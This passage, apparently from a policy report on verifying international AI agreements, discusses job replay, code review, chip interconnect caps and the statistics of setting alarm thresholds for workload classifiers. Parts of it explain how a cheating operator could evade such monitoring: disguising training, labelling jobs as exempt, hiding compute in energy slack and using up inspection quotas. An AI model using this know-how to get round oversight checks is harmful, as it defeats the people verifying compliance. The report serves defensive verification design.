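The system would need no new kind of AI chip. The working draft's target is a cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. Operators would also have to store the underlying data for as long as the verifier might ask for them. If a disk failed, the operator could no longer produce data matching the verifier's hashes, which would look the same as withholding evidence. An agreement would therefore need to specify how many records an operator may lose.

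Although hashes reveal nothing about a job's contents, the reports that follow the checks reveal a little. Daley points out that even a series of summary reports may show when a laboratory runs its experiments, and that a rival could reanalyse stored reports years later with better tools.

### Re-running a sample on trusted machines

A matching hash shows only that the operator has not altered a record since sealing it. The verifier also needs to know that the chips did the work in the record, which replay can check. Scher and Thiergart write that, ideally, the trusted data centre that repeats the sampled work would report only whether the results match.

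Building a data centre that both sides trust is difficult. If one side supplies the chips, the other will suspect hidden functions, and the machines must also hold the operator's code and perhaps its model. Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre could require new AI hardware or very strict security. *A system overview* proposes having several simple devices, built by different parties, repeat the critical steps and compare results. The plan is to switch later to zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical. These let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

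Replay can also produce false alarms, because an honestly reported job can fail an exact comparison with its rerun. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. An AI chip divides its work among many small processors and may not add their results in the same order every time. When a model generates text, this occasionally changes a word, which may change every word after it.

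Operators can force a fixed order, which may slow the chips, or the two sides can accept small differences. The size of the difference they accept is then another threshold, with the same trade-off between false alarms and room for cheating. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* warns that developers might have to redesign their models and software to remove it. The company is developing a competing method, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but operators would face some extra work either way.

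Replay suits unusual jobs better than approved signatures do. A trusted machine can repeat an earthquake simulation even if no inspector has seen one before, as long as the operator hands over the program and its inputs. Sites with secret inputs, such as weapons laboratories, could not hand them over.

### Reading the code

Replay shows that a job ran as recorded, but someone must still decide whether the agreement permits it. If a program updates a model's weights in an unfamiliar way, a reviewer may have to read the code to learn how large the run was and which model it changed. Of the three ways to clear a job, code review discloses the most. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments might one day guard model weights and designs as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. They therefore suggest giving reviewers access only long enough to approve the program and record its signature.

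Reviewers would also be expensive and hard to keep. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate without such engineers would probably misunderstand honest programs more often and ask more questions about them.

Unfamiliar code is also a weak sign of guilt, because research laboratories write it every day. Reviewers still have reason to distrust it, since Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to deceive a partial replay as an unsolved problem. Reviewing a new program before its first run would spare a laboratory from having to defend it under suspicion, although the wait would slow its research.

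### Whether one check is enough to accuse

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and the others would back it up. The layers' effect on false alarms depends on how an agreement combines them.

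In an invented example, six independent checks examine the same job, and each detects forbidden training 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags permitted work 1 per cent of the time. If a flag from any one check starts an inquiry, the combined false-alarm rate is 5.9 per cent. If at least two must agree, it falls to 0.15 per cent, while detection stays at 99.8 per cent. Real checks would be less independent, because a simulation whose power use resembles training may also have similar network traffic, and interviews and whistleblowers do not score individual jobs. Even so, two partly independent checks should spare most innocent operators from suspicion, provided the agreement does not treat every flag as a finding.

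Many of these tools do not yet exist in a form that rivals could rely on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, though some would require major investment in monitoring infrastructure. It projects that, with serious effort, the regulation of AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. Until then, a sensor that already works might flag an honest operator who has no trusted machine on which to replay the job.

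American and Chinese researchers could measure these error rates together before any treaty exists. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), which has contributors from both countries, discusses research that both sides could trust and says that the available mechanisms differ in maturity. It also recommends turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For a flagged job, a claim such as "this program changed no weights" would be much easier to settle than a general promise of compliance.

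### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach would prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. Large runs need heavy traffic between chips, whereas a model copy doing inference only receives prompts and returns answers. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within a small group, or pod, and slow the links between pods. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of about 128 chips and consider the approach one of the most promising, because inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code.

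In a project that Scher supervised, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*) built a small prototype from two connected machines, each with two chips, and measured the traffic between them. Training averaged about one gigabyte per second and text generation about ten kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. A form of training in which the machines communicate rarely cut total traffic a hundredfold, but its regular bursts still stood out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin settled on a limit of one megabyte per second and an alert for any pair of machines that exchanged more than two gigabytes in an hour.

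Their tests included only a few kinds of permitted work, and some of it came close to the limit of one megabyte per second. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second, so a busier service could exceed the limit. Loading a model onto the chips broke the limit every time. At one megabyte per second, a model with 671 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take more than two weeks to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or having inspectors check the model on a trusted server before it loads.

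The limit would also have to grow with the size of the pod. By the proposal's estimate, a group of 72 modern chips serving text at full speed needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, which exceeds both the prototype's limit and the ten-megabit default proposed for inspections. Training needs so much more bandwidth that inspectors could set the limit 100 times higher and still block ordinary large runs, but the higher limit would leave more room for training methods that communicate little.

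Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a strict limit risks false positives, but do not estimate how often these would occur. They did not test weather simulation, research experiments or reinforcement learning. Under their procedure, an operator must accept the default limit unless it can show that its inference needs more, so every unusual operator has to explain itself before anyone suspects it of anything. Their prototype ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify the readings, so a real agreement would need equipment that both sides had checked.

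A limit can work as an alarm, which produces flags that someone must explain, or as a physical cap, which produces none. Under a cap, no government has to accuse another and no operator has to explain a job, but permitted jobs that need faster links run too slowly to be useful. Operators would face this restriction every day, whether or not anyone was cheating.

In Lucid Computing's version, each pod may run only inference, and a router sends customers' requests to pods at random. Any web searches or programs a model needs must run outside the pod. The company expects modest changes for simple services but serious disruption for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and custom research software. Nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it when the company published it. For models smaller than today's largest, it would give weaker assurance than replay. But verifiers would see no model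 weights or customer data, and operators would not have to make their calculations exactly repeatable.

A cap would mainly affect honest operators whose work doesn't fit inside one pod. The Sarbakysh and Moskvin limit covers only traffic between pods, so it would not affect a hospital that adapts a small model on a few chips. A weather centre whose simulation spans hundreds of chips would need an exemption, and so would any company that trains permitted models at scale. A state could keep a few declared sites with fast links for such work and cap the rest. Inspectors would then need workload classifiers only at the exempt sites and would have far fewer flags to explain, although those sites would run most of the jobs that look like training.

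## A worked example: choosing thresholds for a hypothetical agreement

Even with caps on the links between chips, an agreement would need classifiers at some sites, and someone would have to choose their thresholds. No agreement is in force that could supply real figures, so this example uses an invented one. It covers 200 sites, each running 50 large jobs a month, and a classifier gives one verdict per job, for a total of 120,000 verdicts a year.

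| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, and large jobs per site per month | 200 and 50 | assumed |
| False-alarm rate per job | 1% or 0.1% | assumed |
| Detection rate for undisguised training | 99% | assumed; Rahman and Tajdari published 98.9% for 30-second windows |
| Detection rate for the hardest disguise | 43% | published by Rahman and Tajdari for single chips; assumed to hold for whole jobs |
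| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | assumed |
| Cost of a miss | 100 times a false alarm | assumed |
| Each review of a flag | clears 95% of false flags, passes on 90% of real ones | assumed |

### False flags in a year

Nearly all the jobs are permitted. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,200 of them a year, or six per site. At 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 120. To average one false flag a year across the whole agreement, the rate would have to be about 1 in 120,000. Even then, if false flags occur independently, about a quarter of years would have two or more.

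A large job lasts for days, while existing detectors score seconds or minutes, so the agreement needs a way to combine many scores into one verdict. Kimpson and colleagues used a method that limits false alarms over a whole job, however long the monitor watches. For each five-minute window they calculated *p*, the share of simulated permitted windows that scored at least as high, and converted it into a factor

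$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}.$$

A typical permitted window, with *p* = 0.5, gives a factor of 0.71. A window with *p* = 0.01, as unusual as only 1 in 100 permitted windows, gives a factor of 5. The monitor multiplies the factors as they arrive and flags the job if the product passes 1,000. For permitted work the factor averages 1, so the product does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

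This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, a rate of 0.15 per cent with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.44 per cent. At that rate the hypothetical agreement would produce 180 false flags a year, with a margin of error from 60 to about 530. The guarantee also assumes that permitted windows are independent of one another. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated, for example because the same background work runs for weeks.

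### Proving that false alarms are rare

Before relying on a rate of 1 in 120,000, a government would want evidence for it. Suppose testers run *n* jobs that they know to be permitted, and the classifier flags none of them. If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 per cent gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

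By the statisticians' rule of three, after *n* trials without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 120,000 therefore takes about 360,000 permitted jobs without an error, which is three years of the agreement's entire workload. If the classifier made one error during the test, the testers would need about 570,000 jobs.

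Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, stresses that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug doesn't cause it. The rule applies separately to each subgroup, such as patients in one age group. Likewise, a classifier's lack of errors on 300,000 chatbot jobs is no evidence of how often it would make errors on weather simulations.

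Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent would take only 3,000 error-free jobs, but the published collections are too small even for that. Rahman and Tajdari ran 537 permitted jobs. Even if their classifier had judged them all correctly, the rule would support only a rate below about 0.6 per cent, or about 5 per cent if repeated runs of the same program count once, since there were fewer than 60 distinct programs. The 420 permitted recordings in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cover 42 workloads, so the corresponding limits are 0.7 and 7 per cent. Kimpson's detector raised no alarms during 0.475 hours of text generation on the test day, but by the same arithmetic the true rate could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

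### Choosing a threshold from the two costs

A verifier can also work out a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let *C*_F be the cost of a false alarm, *C*_M the cost of a miss and π the base rate. The evidence ratio Λ is how many times more likely a job's signal would be if the job were forbidden training than if it were permitted. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the job is forbidden are Λπ/(1 − π). Flagging the job is the cheaper choice on average when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm:

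$$\Lambda\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,C_M > C_F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Lambda>\frac{C_F}{C_M}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 999, or about 10. A job exactly at this threshold has only a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden. It is still worth flagging because 100 false alarms are no worse than one miss. But a government whose job was flagged at this threshold would be right to object if its rival called the flag evidence of cheating.

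The next table shows how the errors change with the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. It assumes that the scores of permitted and forbidden jobs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives 1 per cent false alarms and 99 per cent detection. The base rate is 1 in 1,000 throughout.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Evidence ratio needed for a flag | False flags a year | Forbidden training flagged |
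|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | about 290 | 97% |
| 10 | 100 | about 55 | 91% |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 8 | 80% |

In practice, false flags would probably fall more slowly than this as the threshold rises, because some kinds of permitted work score high every time they run.

Suppose two states accept the same classifier and the same test results. One believes that a secret training run could decide a war, and rates a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The other expects its rival to use queries for spying, and rates a miss as only 10 times as bad. The first state wants a threshold that produces 1,200 false flags a year, and the second wants one that produces 55. More testing would not settle this, because they disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

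States that expect different rates of forbidden jobs will prefer different thresholds, just as states with different costs do. A state that expects 1 job in 100 to be forbidden needs an evidence ratio about ten times lower than one that expects 1 in 1,000. An honest government also knows that any flag at its own sites is false, so it has reason to want a high threshold there and a low one at its rival's sites.

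The assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000 is high, since it would mean 120 forbidden jobs a year. With only one forbidden job a year and the same costs, the required ratio rises from 10 to about 1,200. The rule can also show how a chosen threshold weighs misses against false alarms. In the bell-curve model, holding false flags to one a year takes a ratio of about 10,000 and catches only 64 per cent of forbidden training. A government that insisted on this limit while expecting one violation a year would be treating a miss as only about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, a weighting it might not accept if it were stated openly.

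### Two reviews before an inspection

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. The rule therefore supports a low threshold for a technical query, which the operator answers from its records, and a much higher standard of evidence for an inspection. A series of reviews can supply that evidence.

Suppose each of the 1,200 false flags first prompts a technical query, and flags the operator cannot clear go to a joint review by specialists from both states. If operators clear 95 per cent of the false flags, 60 a year reach the joint review, or about one a week. If the specialists clear 95 per cent of those, 3 a year lead to an inspection.

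Reviewers also dismiss some real cases, because a violator can give a false explanation that they believe. If each stage passes on 90 per cent of real cases, the share of undisguised forbidden training that reaches an inspection falls from 99 to 80 per cent (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the hardest disguise, the share falls from 43 to 35 per cent.

Raising the threshold alone could also cut inspections of innocent sites to three a year, but in the bell-curve model the classifier would then catch only about 72 per cent of undisguised training. The reviews do better because they add new evidence. They also clear most innocent operators before diplomats get involved. If there were one forbidden job a year, inspectors would make about four visits a year, three of them to innocent sites.

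Reviewers could be stricter about dismissing cases. If each stage passed on 95 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of false ones, overall detection would rise to 89 per cent, and inspectors would visit 12 innocent sites a year, nine more than before. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an inspection that finds nothing, the change is worthwhile only if there is at least one forbidden job a year, because at that rate the added detection is worth about nine false alarms. Stricter review helps much less against the hardest disguise, because the classifier fails to flag 57 per cent of training disguised that way, so reviewers never see it.

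### Why repeated checks help less than expected

False flags fall from 1,200 to 3 only if the two reviews fail independently. But a flag that is hard to clear once is likely to be hard to clear again. A weapons laboratory cannot show its inputs to either set of reviewers, and a cloud provider that has lost a customer's records cannot give them to either set.

Suppose 5 per cent of false flags, or 60 a year, are of this kind, and each review clears only one in five of them. The query then sends 48 of the 60 on to the joint review. If it also sends on 12 of the other 1,140 false flags, it still clears 95 per cent overall. The joint review is just as good, but it receives mostly hard cases and sends 38 of the 48 on to inspection. That makes about 38 inspections a year instead of 3, at the same few sites every year. A third review of the same kind would still leave about 31.

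Detection has the same problem. If the classifier had an independent 43 per cent chance each month of catching a disguised run, it would catch a six-month run about 96 per cent of the time. But a disguise that evades the classifier in January will probably evade it in June. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the monitor caught 44 per cent of the hardest runs within an hour. For 25 of the 200 runs, however, the factors did not grow on average, so the test would not have caught them however long it ran.

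A second check therefore helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence from the first, such as replaying a job that a power meter has flagged.

### When the cheat knows the threshold

The cost rule treats the base rate as fixed, but a state that is thinking of cheating will look at the threshold first. Suppose it would gain *G* from an undetected run and lose *L* if caught, and that it is caught with probability *d*. Cheating pays when

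$$(1-d)\,G>d\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad G>\frac{d}{1-d}\,L.$$

At the 80 per cent overall detection rate, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than four times the loss. At 35 per cent, a gain of just over half the loss is enough. Deterrence depends on the lower rate, because a cheat would choose the disguise.

Computer security researchers have studied this problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) models alerts that sometimes go off by chance when nobody is attacking. If responding to a false alarm is very expensive, the defender sets the threshold so high that it responds only when an attack is almost certain. An attacker who knows the threshold and can count the alerts continues until the count reaches it, then stops. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) notes that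 a low threshold forces attackers to weaken their attacks to stay hidden.

Two other studies support varying the threshold at random. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites a finding that random thresholds may force an attacker to use less efficient attacks. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), the defender's best strategy is sometimes to choose with equal probability among a range of thresholds.

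Suppose the classifier in the hypothetical agreement flags jobs at a known evidence ratio of 10. A cheater that can keep its ratio at 9 is never flagged. If the verifier instead draws the threshold at random each month from between 2 and 10, the same cheater has a 7 in 8 chance of being flagged in any month, and must stay below 2 to be sure of avoiding a flag. That would mean disguising its jobs more heavily, which usually takes more computing. In the bell-curve model, the annual rate of false flags would vary between about 290 and 800, depending on the threshold drawn.

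A random threshold has a political drawback, because a host could be flagged in March for the same kind of job that passed in February. The two states could reduce the suspicion of bias by publishing the range and jointly drawing the threshold from it after each month's signals are recorded. Neither could then adjust its jobs or accusations to fit the threshold. These models come from company networks, where the defender can change a setting overnight, so they are better evidence for randomizing the threshold than for any particular range.

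### Exemptions as hiding places

A host that receives the same false flag every month will ask for an exemption. Suppose that 2,400 of the 120,000 jobs are unusual, such as weather simulations and permitted reinforcement learning, and that the classifier flags 45 per cent of them. If it flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it again produces about 1,200 false flags a year, and nine in ten come from the unusual jobs, which are 2 per cent of all jobs. Exempting them would remove 1,080 false flags.

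The exemption would also let a cheat avoid detection by giving its training run an exempt label. Before the exemption, the classifier flagged 99 per cent of undisguised forbidden training, whatever the operator called it. Afterwards it would flag none that carried an exempt label. Auditors who planted forbidden jobs at random would miss this problem, because they would still measure 97 per cent detection.

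The cost rule also gives a reason against exemptions. If all 120 assumed forbidden jobs moved into the exempt group, about 1 job in 20 there would be forbidden, and the evidence ratio needed for a flag would fall from 10 to about 0.2. The verifier should then watch those jobs more closely than any others.

Exempt work can also provide cover when it is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter cannot rule out. Their verifier raises no alarm as long as honest work could explain the total energy, so hidden work can use any energy that the declared job might have needed but didn't. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the hidden share of the machine's capacity can be as large as

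$$h\times\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}},$$

where *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of one declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the cost of a hidden one. Suppose a simulation uses half the machine and its energy cost per operation could be anywhere from 1 to 1.4 units. If hidden operations cost 1 unit each, they could fill a fifth of the machine. An exempt job that no inspector has studied would have an especially wide range.

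On NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 per cent of declared capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a faster number format. A schedule that matched the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. With every extra restriction in the study, including the right to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. An agreement should therefore set a lower bar for re-running jobs that it exempts from the classifier.

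Exemptions can also weaken the monitor for every other job. Kimpson fitted one detector only to text generation, and it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip sat idle. An official might respond to complaints about these false alarms by adding idle recordings to the set that determines the threshold. When Kimpson tested this change without refitting the detector, the threshold was 0.786, compared with 0.629 for the properly fitted detector. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on text generation.

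Kimpson recommends testing the monitor by running known training jobs. The working detector flagged all of this training, and the blinded one flagged 0.17 per cent. The test jobs must resemble the disguised runs that inspectors worry about, because a detector with a slightly raised threshold can still catch undisguised training but miss a disguised run. An agreement could require such a test after every change that a host requests.

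### Fixed thresholds, thresholds by job type and quotas

The agreement could give the unusual jobs a higher threshold instead of exempting them. Suppose this lowers their false-alarm rate from 45 to 5 per cent and the detection rate for undisguised training among them from 99 to 50 per cent. The table compares the three rules for a cheat that knows which kind of job is treated most leniently. It leaves out the reviews.

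| Rule | False flags a year | Chance that the classifier flags the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all jobs | about 1,200 | 99% |
| Higher threshold for unusual jobs | about 240 | 50% |
| No monitoring of unusual jobs | about 120 | 0% |

A single threshold is the simplest to negotiate and prevents operators from getting a looser threshold by mislabelling a workload, but its false flags fall mainly on a few weather centres and research laboratories. Separate thresholds for different types of workload spread the false flags more evenly. Scher and Thiergart expect a large fraction of AI chips to run inference on relatively few types of workload, so a short list of thresholds could cover most jobs. They also expect a model answering questions about sport to look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity, so inspectors could study the model on harmless questions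 without examining the sensitive ones.

The remaining jobs are harder because each new category needs its own tests. By the rule of three, showing a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1 per cent for each of 50 categories would take 150,000 error-free jobs. Narrow categories would also give operators more labels to choose from.

A better arrangement would relax the threshold only where the operator accepts another check. For example, the verifier could replay a random tenth of the 2,400 unusual jobs. That is 240 replays a year, about one per site, each replacing several false flags. If an operator spread a forbidden run over 12 of these jobs, there would be a 72 per cent chance of at least one replay, in addition to the classifier's check. The agreement would also need to limit each site's total computing for unusual jobs, since an operator could otherwise hide a run in the largest job.

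An inspection quota would limit the number of visits but not the number of flags. Suppose inspectors may make 12 visits a year. If the two reviews fail independently, only three or four cases a year reach inspection, and the quota has no effect. If the reviews leave about 38 false cases, as in the example of hard flags, a real case that reaches this stage has a 30 per cent chance of being inspected. Overall detection of undisguised training then falls from 80 to about 24 per cent. The quota protects hosts from a hostile rival, as it might have done in 1963, but it also means that poor reviews greatly reduce detection.

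A host can also count how many inspections remain, and once the inspectors have used the last one, it can cheat safely until the next year. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends an older model of this problem by Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods. In the smallest case, there is one inspection and two periods. If the inspector scores 1 for a caught violation, −1 for a missed one and 0 for no violation, the best plan is to visit in the first period only one time in three, and otherwise to save the visit for the second.

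*Recursive Inspection Games* also finds that an inspector does better by announcing its plan and committing to it. The inspector announces the probabilities of a visit, so the host still doesn't know when one will come. An agreement could therefore state how inspectors choose among unresolved cases and reserve some visits for the last months of the year.

A quota would also give a cheating host a reason to want false alarms early in the year, because each visit that finds nothing brings the host closer to using up the quota and having no more inspections that year. The agreement could remove that reason by not counting a visit against the quota when the host had failed to keep records that would have cleared the flag.
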